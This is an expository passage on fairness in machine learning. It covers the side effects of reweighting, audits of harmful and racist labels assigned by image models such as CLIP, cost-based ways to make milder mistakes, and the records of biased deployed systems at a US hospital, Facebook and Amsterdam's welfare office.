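| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, 60% of the women and 60% of the men got the job. Reweighting is easy to apply because it changes no labels and works with any training procedure that accepts weights. The city of Amsterdam used it in a program for screening welfare applications.

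Kamiran and Calders designed the method for data that record discrimination, such as the files of an employment bureau whose clients had favoured white men for senior posts. In such data, the difference in outcomes between groups is the error. But the formula removes any such difference, including a real one. If a disease is more common in one group, reweighting gives patients in that group who have the disease a weight below 1.

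Making positive labels equally common in two groups is a different goal from making their error rates equal, but engineers often use reweighting to narrow gaps in error rates.

### A simulation of who pays for reweighting

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested the method on simulated patients, whose true condition they knew. Each dataset contained 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A made up 20% or 50% of each dataset. The condition affected 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. The researchers ran each of the six combinations 3,000 times, each time training the same classifiers with and without the weights and flagging anyone with a score above 0.5.

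When both groups had the same base rate, reweighting changed almost nothing. When the base rates differed, it brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but partly because the classifier missed more cases in the group where the condition was more common. This harm was greatest when that group was small.

In the datasets where group A was 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members had the condition, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of the cases in group A before reweighting and 36.8% afterwards. This added about 82 missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' false negative rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about 74% of that reduction came from missing more cases in group A. The rest came from missing fewer in group B.

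The size of the group with the higher base rate made a large difference:

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The reported averages make it possible to work out why. In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 people in group A, reweighting changes the results by roughly these amounts:

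| | People flagged | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (2,000 people) | 31 fewer | 16 more | 14 fewer |
| Group B (8,000 people) | 34 more | 17 fewer | 17 more |

Reweighting moved missed cases from the large group to the small one and raised the total number of errors by only about two. A team that checked only accuracy would not notice the change, but it would see an improvement if it also checked the gap between the groups.

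When the condition was less common in the small group, reweighting had the opposite effect, cutting that group's false negative rate by 11.2 points and raising the large group's by 2.0. Anyone who considers the small group disadvantaged would welcome this result.

Ionescu and colleagues explain the pattern with the odds. For a logistic regression that uses group membership as an input, reweighting adds this amount to the log-odds of everyone in group g:

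$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}$$

Here p is the base rate in the whole population and p_g is the base rate in the group. In the example, p is 10.7% and group A's base rate is 13.5%, so the shift is −0.26, which multiplies the odds by 0.77. Group B's shift is only +0.08. The larger group has more influence on the overall base rate, so its rate is always closer to the overall rate and its scores move less.

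The shift has the same effect as giving the groups different thresholds. A cut-off of 0.5 on the weighted scores corresponds to a true risk of about 56% in group A and 48% in group B. The weights therefore treat a missed case as 0.77 times as bad as a false alarm in group A and 1.08 times as bad in group B. It's hard to imagine a doctor stating those error costs, but a team that applies the formula adopts them without noticing. This is a clear case of misencoding by a method intended to prevent unfair errors.

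The result did not depend on logistic regression. For the small group with the higher base rate, the false negative rate rose under all six classifiers:

| Classifier | Rise in false negative rate |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.1 points |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 6.2 points |
| Small neural network | 5.8 points |
| Random forest | 5.0 points |
| Decision tree | 4.5 points |
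| Gradient boosting | 3.9 points |

With the decision tree, reweighting widened the gap between the two groups' false negative rates from 0.3 to 4.3 points and reversed which group had the higher rate.

The neural network had only 48 units in its two hidden layers. In a much larger network, weighting the groups might have less effect, which would reduce both the benefits and the damage.

### What accurate labels leave out

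The simulated labels were accurate, so Ionescu and colleagues could attribute the extra missed cases to reweighting alone. Real medical records are less reliable, and their errors can reverse the conclusion. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression in the United States, where women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated. Suppose 13.5% of the women in a minority group have the condition but clinics record only half of the cases. The group's base rate then appears to be 6.75%, below the majority's 10%. Reweighting would raise these women's scores, and the program would find some of the cases the clinics had missed.

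This improvement would look like a rise in false alarms when measured against the records. A team with only the records can't tell whether it is correcting a gap in screening or distorting accurate data. To find out, it needs evidence from outside the training set, such as a survey that screens women from both groups in the same way.

Old lending decisions raise a similar problem. If a bank's staff turned down qualified Black applicants, the records list them as refused, and a classifier whose decisions differ from those records may be making better ones. The simulations don't cover this case, so they aren't evidence against reweighting there.

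The experiments were also simplified in other ways. The patients' other characteristics had no connection with their group, so a classifier could tell the groups apart only if group membership was one of its inputs. Hospitals often remove race from a program's inputs, but the program may then pick up group differences through related facts such as a patient's postcode, and the weights may act less predictably. Ionescu and colleagues tested only one threshold, 50%, which is high for a serious disease. At a threshold of 10%, different patients would be close to the threshold, and the number of extra missed cases could be larger or smaller. They also considered only two groups at a time and didn't compare reweighting with other ways of narrowing the gap.

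### The dispute over levelling down

In the simulation, group B gained something from group A's loss, but some methods reduce a gap by making one group worse off without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose a screening program misses 10% of cancers in one group and 30% in another. If its developers can't improve on the 30%, they can make the rates equal by missing 30% in both groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness methods achieve fairness by harming the groups that were doing better, because most researchers define fairness simply as a small gap between groups.

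The argument for equal error rates is serious, and it is clearest when the errors are accusations. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen discusses critics' objection that a program used by US courts wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black offenders than for white ones. Everyone may benefit if courts predict crime well, but people who are wrongly flagged bear the harm, and here that happens to one group more often than the other. A common reply is that fairness requires only calibration, which means that a score has the same meaning in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts this, because in ordinary settings such as hiring we don't treat a lack of calibration as unfair in itself.

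Supporters of equal error rates can also argue that an institution owes equal treatment to the people it judges, so the gap wrongs the second group even when closing it would help nobody. They needn't think more missed cancers would be good. On this view, the hospital has a duty to fix the program, but levelling down is a bad way to do it. There is also a practical argument that a company barred from releasing a product with unequal error rates has more reason to collect better data on the group with the higher error rate than a company free to leave the gap alone.

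The opposing view is more convincing for cancer screening. A patient whose tumour goes undetected gains nothing from knowing that the program misses as many tumours in other groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* therefore proposes levelling up, which means setting a maximum level of harm h that applies to each group separately:

$$\text{false negative rate in group } g \le h \quad\text{for every } g$$

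With h = 15%, the hospital would have to halve the second group's 30% and could leave the first group's 10% as it is. Unlike worst-group training, this rule doesn't require making results any worse for the first group once the second is below the limit. But the designers have to choose h, so they must say openly how many missed cancers they consider acceptable.

Levelling up was possible in the simulation. Reweighting had the same effect as a threshold of 56% for group A and 48% for group B. A clinic could instead keep 50% for group A and use 48% for group B. It would then find the same 17 extra cases in group B without missing the 16 extra cases that reweighting missed in group A. Like reweighting, it would flag 17 more healthy people in group B, but it would also have 14 more false alarms in group A than reweighting did. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in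 medicine, this is better than reweighting.

But a limit on missed cases can't be the only rule, since a program that flags everybody would satisfy it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) raises this objection and answers that unnecessary treatment also has downsides and that resources are usually limited. The 34 extra people flagged in group B would need follow-up appointments. If the clinic has no spare appointments, it has to take them from other patients, and reweighting in effect took 31 of them from group A. The clinic could take them from group B's lowest-scoring patients instead, but then group B would gain nothing.

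## Experiments that count harmful labels

The experiments on class and group weights measure a classifier's error rates, in which an insulting label counts the same as a harmless mistake. Other researchers list labels that would degrade or accuse a person, run photos of people through a model, and count how often it picks one of those labels. The results range from almost never to almost always, largely because the researchers gave the models different labels to choose from.

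### OpenAI's test of CLIP

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed set of labels. OpenAI trained it on pictures paired with text, and it scores how well any phrase matches any picture. Whoever uses it as a classifier writes the labels. CLIP gives each label i a similarity s_i to the photo, and a formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(i)=\frac{e^{100\,s_i}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

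The factor of 100 magnifies small differences. If "woman" has a similarity of 0.23 and "thief" has 0.25, "thief" gets about seven times the probability of "woman". The probabilities always add up to 1, so one label gets the highest probability even when none fits.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) ran CLIP on 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced across seven racial groups. The labels included 14 combinations of race and sex, such as "Black woman" and "Indian man". They added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

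CLIP gave 4.9% of the photos a non-human label. The rate was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other racial group. By contrast, CLIP gave crime-related labels to white people more often (24.9%) than to Black people (16.4%). It gave these labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

Children and teenagers fared worst. Among those aged 3 to 9, 35% received one of the seven harmful labels. The researchers then added one more label, "child", and ran the test again:

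| Age | Harmful labels, original set | Harmful labels, with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |

### The label set as part of the objective

The rate for the younger children fell by 88% between the two tests, although CLIP's loss, training pictures and parameters stayed the same. This is probably because the original labels for people described adults. A photo of a small boy matched "Indian man" poorly, so "animal" could rank first with only a mediocre score until a better label was available.

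Leaving out a label has the same effect as giving it an infinite penalty in the cost matrix, because the classifier will never choose it. If the list includes "criminal" without an extra penalty, a false accusation is penalised no more than any other mistake. The label set therefore determines part of what the classifier optimises, even when someone else trained the model and the user has no access to the loss.

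Adding the label "child" helped only the people it described, and the rate of harmful labels for people in their thirties barely changed. For them, deleting the crime-related labels would be simpler, since no photo of a face can show that someone is a thief. Deleting "gorilla" is harder to justify because it is the right label for some photos.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how the choice of threshold affects the labels, using photos of members of the US Congress. When they accepted every label with a probability above 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator".

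These rates don't estimate how often products insult people, because the researchers chose to put insults on the list of labels. An online shop that used CLIP to sort pictures of shoes would have no reason to include "thief" as a label. A photo app that labels pictures from zoo trips does need animal names, so the non-human results are more relevant to ordinary products.

### An indicator for other classifiers

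*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a procedure for classifiers with a fixed set of labels. An engineer first sorts the labels into human, non-human and crime-related. The classifier then labels about 3,000 photos of faces and 44,000 images of people cut out of everyday photos. For each group of people, the engineer records the share with at least one harmful label among the classifier's top five, counting only labels above a chosen confidence threshold.

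In this procedure, whether a label counts as harmful depends on both the label and the photo. An earlier cleanup of ImageNet's labels had marked "gorilla" as safe because it is a legitimate name for an animal. Goyal and colleagues count it as harmful when a classifier assigns it to a person. They count "dog" as harmful for a close-up of a face, but not automatically for an everyday photo, because the person might be holding a dog.

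The experiments counted harmful labels to compare ways of training the same network. On the faces, networks trained on unlabelled pictures gave fewer harmful labels than networks trained with labels, and the differences between groups were smaller. Networks trained with labels were also more confident in their harmful labels, so removing those labels required a higher confidence threshold. On the everyday photos, networks trained on Instagram pictures were among the worst whatever the training method, which suggests that the data mattered more than the method there. Increasing the number of unlabelled Instagram pictures from 1 million to 1 billion reduced harmful labels, clearly on the faces and modestly on the everyday photos.

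### Larger training sets and the label "criminal"

A year later, another audit found that more data made things worse. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, tested models on 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. They kept OpenAI's seven harmful labels but offered only one harmless alternative, "human being". They compared two models of the same design as CLIP, one trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and the other on 2 billion:

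| | 400 million pictures | 2 billion pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

A team that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the second model. The larger dataset also had a higher share of hateful captions, but the rise from 0.30% to 0.34% seems too small to explain a fivefold increase by itself.

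*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 14 models, found that the effect of more data depends on the size of the model. More data again led to more "criminal" labels for Black and Latino men in the large models, but to fewer in the smaller ones. One small model trained on 400 million pictures labeled 99.5% of the Black men as criminals, while its counterpart trained on 2 billion labeled 79.6% that way. The follow-up also found that the label "human being" became more common with more data, whereas the first audit had found that it halved. The results for each combination of model and dataset come from only one or two training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

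The pictures themselves contain the association. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the apparent sex and race of nearly 200 million people in the smaller of the two datasets. People labeled male, Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A simple linear formula based on how often men and women appeared with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on the data. This is good evidence for the data explanation, at least for gender. It also fits with a fault in the objective, since a model trained to match pictures with their captions learns the associations in those captions, and the loss includes no penalty for linking a group of people with crime.

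*DataComp* (2023), a project that compares training sets for models like CLIP, repeated OpenAI's test on FairFace with two models. One had learned from filtered web pictures with blurred faces, and the other from a mixture that included unblurred ones. Neither gave a non-human label to more than 0.1% of any racial group. But both gave many people crime-related labels:

| Group | CLIP | *DataComp*, filtered pictures | *DataComp*, mixture |
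|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

East Asians had the lowest rate with CLIP and the second-highest with the last model. The ranking of the groups seems to depend heavily on the training images, so a company can't assume that a new model will harm the same groups as the old one.

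### CLIP, BLIP-2 and a thousand labels

In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP and a newer model, BLIP-2, on faces from more than 26,000 videos. They used the thousand ImageNet labels, mostly animals and objects, and added "people" and "face". They counted a prediction as harmful if at least three of the top five labels came from a list of 18 primates, "pig" and "cockroach".

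Across the models, 72.9% of the predictions for people with the darkest skin were harmful, compared with 21.6% for people with the lightest. For BLIP-2, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The researchers conclude that BLIP-2 has the worse disparity because its ratio is nearly 7 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 across the models. But BLIP-2's gap is smaller in percentage points, at 38 against 51, and it gave people with dark skin fewer harmful labels. It was also less confident in its harmful labels, so a confidence threshold would remove more of them.

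The models also differed in which gender they gave harmful labels to more often. One version of CLIP gave them to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. For 245 of the 5,566 people, every video of the person received harmful labels, so chance variation in lighting or pose can't fully explain the results.

### Why the counts disagree

The studies differ most in their label sets. Two of them tested OpenAI's version of CLIP. With 14 harmless labels available, it gave a harmful label to about 18% of the FairFace photos. When "human being" was the only harmless choice, it gave a harmful label to 87% of the Chicago portraits. The wording of that choice explains the higher rate better than the photos do, because the portraits were clear and well lit and should have been easier to classify. Few people caption a portrait "a photo of a human being",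 so the phrase matches almost any face poorly.

The audits that offered a single harmless label are still useful for comparing two training sets, because both models were given the same labels, but their absolute rates are much less informative. The comparison still needs care. Only 9% more of the faces received a harmful label after training on the larger dataset, so some of the rise in "criminal" labels for Black men may have come from faces previously labeled "suspicious person", which is nearly as harmful.

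Near-duplicate labels on the list also raise the counts. With 18 monkeys and apes and only two human labels, a face that gets slightly raised primate scores from the model can have primates in most of its top five labels. The counting rules also differ. OpenAI looked only at the top label, Goyal and colleagues required one harmful label among the top five, and Hazirbas and colleagues required three. Researchers also have to judge which labels are harmful, so "snake", "slug" and "rat" count as harmful in Goyal's study but are ignored in Hazirbas's.

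These explanations don't account for why the rate of non-human labels fell from 4.9% in OpenAI's test to almost nothing in *DataComp*'s. *DataComp* tested the non-human and crime-related labels separately, while OpenAI tested all seven together. Removing the crime-related labels can't make a model choose the non-human ones less often, so the *DataComp* models really were less likely to call these people animals. Blurred faces can't explain the difference either, because the model trained on unblurred faces did equally well.

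### Models from 2025 and 2026

The best of the recent multimodal models usually decline to judge a person by their face when they have the option, but others almost never do. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed 1,505 faces to eight models that accept pictures and text. Many of the questions had "Cannot tell" among the answers, such as whether the person looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. On questions about a person's role or status that no face can answer, the models chose something other than "Cannot tell" at these rates:

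| Model | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.9% |
| InternVL3 | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.1% |
| CogVLM | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 99.0% |

The newer of the two Qwen models did no better than the older one. The rates include harmless guesses such as "law-abiding civilian", so they overstate the number of insults. They also don't show differences between groups. InternVL3's rate of unfavourable answers to healthcare questions was 0.9% for Black people and 0.1% for Asian people, a ninefold difference, but the 0.1% amounts to about one answer. Khazaie and colleagues didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2. None of the multiple-choice questions offered an animal as an answer, so the results don't show whether these models would still call a person a gorilla.

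In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested a primate label on SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture matching a phrase. Its scores for the parts of a picture add up to 1, so it highlights something even when nothing matches. In grids of four people, it highlighted the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog", and 9.2 points more often for crime words than for occupations. In a separate test on real photos of several people, the difference between crime words and occupations was 2.6 points. Four other models showed no such effect for crime words.

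The captions used to train SteerViT to follow phrases never contain the words "criminal" or "thief", yet the model learned to act on both. Searching the captions for these accusations would not have revealed that behavior.

Azizi and colleagues then retrained SteerViT with an extra output for "nothing to point at" and trained it to treat people of different races alike. The difference between "the monkey" and "the dog" disappeared. The new version refused 99.8% of the sensitive words in its training data but only 62% of those that weren't. Google's list of blocked words has the same weakness.

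### Severity as distance in a tree

Lists of harmful labels cover only a few of the possible mistakes. Another approach covers all of them, using the tree of concepts with which Bertinetto and colleagues measured severity. They also tried to train networks to make milder mistakes. One of their methods replaces the single right answer in the loss with a set of partly right ones. If the photo shows class C, the target for class A is

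$$p(A)=\frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

where d is the distance in the tree and β is a setting. Suppose a photo shows a Norfolk terrier, the distance to a Norwich terrier is 0.1 and the distance to a bus is 1. With β = 5, the targets are 62% for Norfolk terrier, 38% for Norwich terrier and 0.4% for bus.

The average mistake became milder, but the networks made more mistakes because of their training targets. When the target for a Norfolk terrier assigns 38% probability to Norwich terrier, training does less to teach the network the difference between the two breeds.

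Karthik and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes in Deep Networks*, looked at how the severities were distributed and found that much of the improvement came from the extra mild mistakes. An invented example with 100 photos shows how this can happen:

| | Mild mistakes (distance 1) | Severe mistakes (distance 9) | Average per mistake | Average per photo |
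|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Tree-trained network | 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

The second network makes all of the first network's severe mistakes and ten more mild ones, yet its average mistake is less severe. Averaging over all the photos, with a distance of 0 for right answers, shows that the second network is worse.

### Applying the costs after training

Karthik and colleagues instead trained with plain cross-entropy, used the tree distances as a cost matrix, and chose the label with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the classifier gives a photo probabilities of 0.40 for bus, 0.35 for Norfolk terrier and 0.25 for Norwich terrier, and the distance is 1 between the terriers and 10 between either terrier and a bus. The expected cost is 6.0 for "bus", 4.25 for "Norfolk terrier" and 4.35 for "Norwich terrier". The classifier outputs "Norfolk terrier", because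 the photo probably shows a terrier.

The method takes a few lines of code and no retraining. It greatly reduced the average distance between the true class and the network's highest-ranked labels, with very little loss of accuracy.

### Whether distance tracks harm

Using distance in a species tree as the cost of a mistake can turn a harmless error about a person into an insult, although tree distance is a reasonable guide to how silly a mistake looks for terriers and buses. Suppose "person" and "gorilla" are 1 apart in the tree and both are 10 from "chair", and a classifier scores a dim photo of a person as chair 0.40, gorilla 0.31 and person 0.29. An ordinary classifier would display the most probable label, "chair", which is absurd but harmless. A classifier that minimizes expected cost would instead display "gorilla", which has an expected cost of 4.29, compared with 4.31 for "person"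 and 6.0 for "chair".

ImageNet's tree keeps people and animals on separate branches, which makes this result less likely. But it also puts "goldfish" as far from "person" as "gorilla" is, although only labeling a person "gorilla" repeats a racist slur. The tree doesn't protect against false accusations either. A criminal is a kind of person, so a tree would put the two labels close together and treat labeling a person "criminal", the most common harmful error in the *DataComp* test, as a mild error.

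Distance is also the same in both directions, but harm usually isn't. Labelling a person "gorilla" made international news, while labelling a gorilla "person" might do little harm. A cost matrix can hold a different value for each direction, and the method Karthik and colleagues used works with any such matrix. The 20 harmful labels and two human labels from the comparison of CLIP and BLIP-2 make 40 harmful confusions out of about a million. An engineer could set the values for those 40 by hand and take the rest, such as those for terriers and buses, from the tree.

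## Records of four deployed systems

Google never published the loss function behind its 2015 error, so any explanation of that error is partly a guess. Four other systems are better documented, and each departed from its designers' intent at a different point. A US hospital program predicted the wrong quantity. Facebook's hate-speech filter treated mild and severe attacks alike. Amsterdam reweighted a welfare model to protect migrants and then saw errors in the opposite direction. British police returned to a threshold they knew produced biased results.

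### A hospital program that predicted costs

Many US hospitals offer extra nursing, phone calls and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. They compared its risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3% for this extra care.

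The product did not use race as an input, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

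Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The gap came from the product's training target, which was each patient's cost over the next year. The product predicted cost about equally well for both races, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Accurate cost predictions therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to see a doctor even with insurance, and that Black patients may trust doctors less and receive different treatment from them.

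To test the effect of the label, they trained three models on the same patients and inputs and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
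| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was slightly better than the others at finding what it was trained to predict. The share of Black patients in the group varied far more, nearly doubling from the first row to the last. A team that compared the models only on how well they found expensive patients would have chosen the first one.

The researchers also contacted the product's maker, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than the white patients. When the two teams combined the cost prediction with a prediction of health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

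This is strong evidence that the target caused the error, because the three models differed only in their target. More records of what patients cost would not have fixed the error, since they would only have made the cost predictions more accurate.

There are two reasons not to put all the blame on the label. The first is that unequal access to care, which the software's designers didn't create, made cost a poor stand-in for illness. The designers could still have chosen another label, though. The second is that a hospital may have wanted to save money, in which case cost was close to its true goal and nobody encoded that goal wrongly. But extra nursing can save only the avoidable part of a patient's costs, so avoidable costs would have fit that goal better, and the model that predicted them selected about 50% more Black patients than the model that predicted total costs.

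The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect target. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses, so a label based on diagnoses probably still understates the needs of people with the worst access to care.

### Facebook's equal treatment of unequal attacks

Facebook bans attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion and sex, and for years its rules did not distinguish between the groups under attack. *Facebook's Secret Censorship Rules Protect White Men from Hate Speech But Not Black Children* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) published training slides for the company's moderators. White men were protected because race and sex were both protected characteristics, but Black children were not, because age was unprotected and combining it with a protected characteristic cancelled the protection.

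Facebook said it removed 22.1 million pieces of hate speech between July and September 2020, and that its software found about 95% of them before any user complained. If the rules count both a sneer at men and a slur against Jews as hate speech, a classifier trained on those rules learns the same label for both.

In December 2020, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly reported in The Washington Post that Facebook was changing how it policed hate speech (*Facebook to start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments, documents show*). Facebook called the project WoW internally, for "worst of the worst". Engineers scored different kinds of attack by how much harm they were thought to do, so that the software would prioritize removing "Gay people are disgusting" over "Men are pigs". Facebook also stopped automatically deleting contemptuous remarks about white people, men and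 Americans. Such remarks still broke the rules, and moderators could remove them if a user complained.

Facebook has not published the scores, but the expected-cost rule shows how they can affect which posts are deleted. Suppose the penalty is 4 for deleting an innocent post, 1 for leaving up a mild attack and 10 for leaving up a severe one. The software should delete a suspected mild attack only when it is more than 80% sure, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For a suspected severe attack, the threshold is 4/(4 + 10), or about 29%. If the penalty for leaving up any attack were 1, the 80% threshold would apply to both kinds, so the software would leave up a post with a 60% chance of being a vicious slur and delete one with an 85% chance of being a joke about men.

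The change cut the software's deletions by about 10,000 posts a day, roughly 4% of the 240,000 or so pieces of hate speech Facebook was removing daily. The mild attacks were therefore a small share of the removals. It is unclear from this figure whether the software also caught more of the severe ones.

A separate leak suggests that it had been missing many of them. *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say* (Solon, 2020, NBC News) describes an internal chart from 2019 that compared what the software deleted with what users reported. The software removed a larger share of attacks on white people than users reported, and a smaller share of attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people.

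Giving every error equal weight in training can explain why the software deleted mild remarks that nobody had reported. It explains less fully why the software missed slurs. Slurs against minorities often use coded words and misspellings, and a classifier with few examples of them would miss them however heavily those errors were weighted. Users may also differ in how readily they report abuse. No published experiment separates these causes, since Facebook hasn't released the results of training the same classifier with and without the severity scores.

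Facebook had written the equal treatment into its rules, rather than leaving a default in place by oversight. One reasonable defence is that a platform that ranks groups by how much protection they deserve has to decide who is vulnerable, and the answer varies by country. A single rule is also easier for thousands of moderators to apply consistently. The opposing argument is that the rule was equal only in form, because "Men are pigs" and a threat-laden slur do very different amounts of damage. Severity scores could also account for the words used as well as the target, which would partly answer the concern about ranking groups.

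In a second article, *Facebook's race-blind practices around hate speech came at the expense of Black users, new documents show* (2021), Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported that senior executives had turned down a fuller version of the plan. The researchers had wanted the software to automatically delete only attacks on the groups that hate speech harms most. By then the company's staff had put numbers on how much worse some errors were than others, and people disagreed only about which numbers to use.

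### Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model

Amsterdam began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers normally do. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of the investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that a city official gave for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem.

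The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use sex, nationality or age. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city gave unusually full access to reporters, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results by group. These are the figures for the first version:

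| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Dutch applicants fared worse on the measure in the last row, however, because flags on them were more often mistakes. Some of these measures cannot all be equal across groups at once when the groups' base rates differ.

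The table implies that staff had marked about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. A model trained on such records will tend to give non-Dutch applicants higher scores even if nationality isn't an input, as long as other inputs correlate with it. It isn't known whether the difference was real or came from how staff judged the applications. Lighthouse Reports warns that caseworkers may have been quicker to call a foreigner's application suspicious, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. But when the city examined its caseworkers' recent decisions, it found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, which makes it harder to argue that the model simply reproduced the caseworkers' bias.

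The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from Westerners. It did the opposite among the rest. On the test data, the two groups then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, which the city had not checked for.

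At this stage, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public register of algorithms, described the model as better than staff at choosing applications and more even-handed on almost every sensitive characteristic. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had already called on the city to stop, arguing that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

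### What happened in the pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023, after the city spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for consultants.

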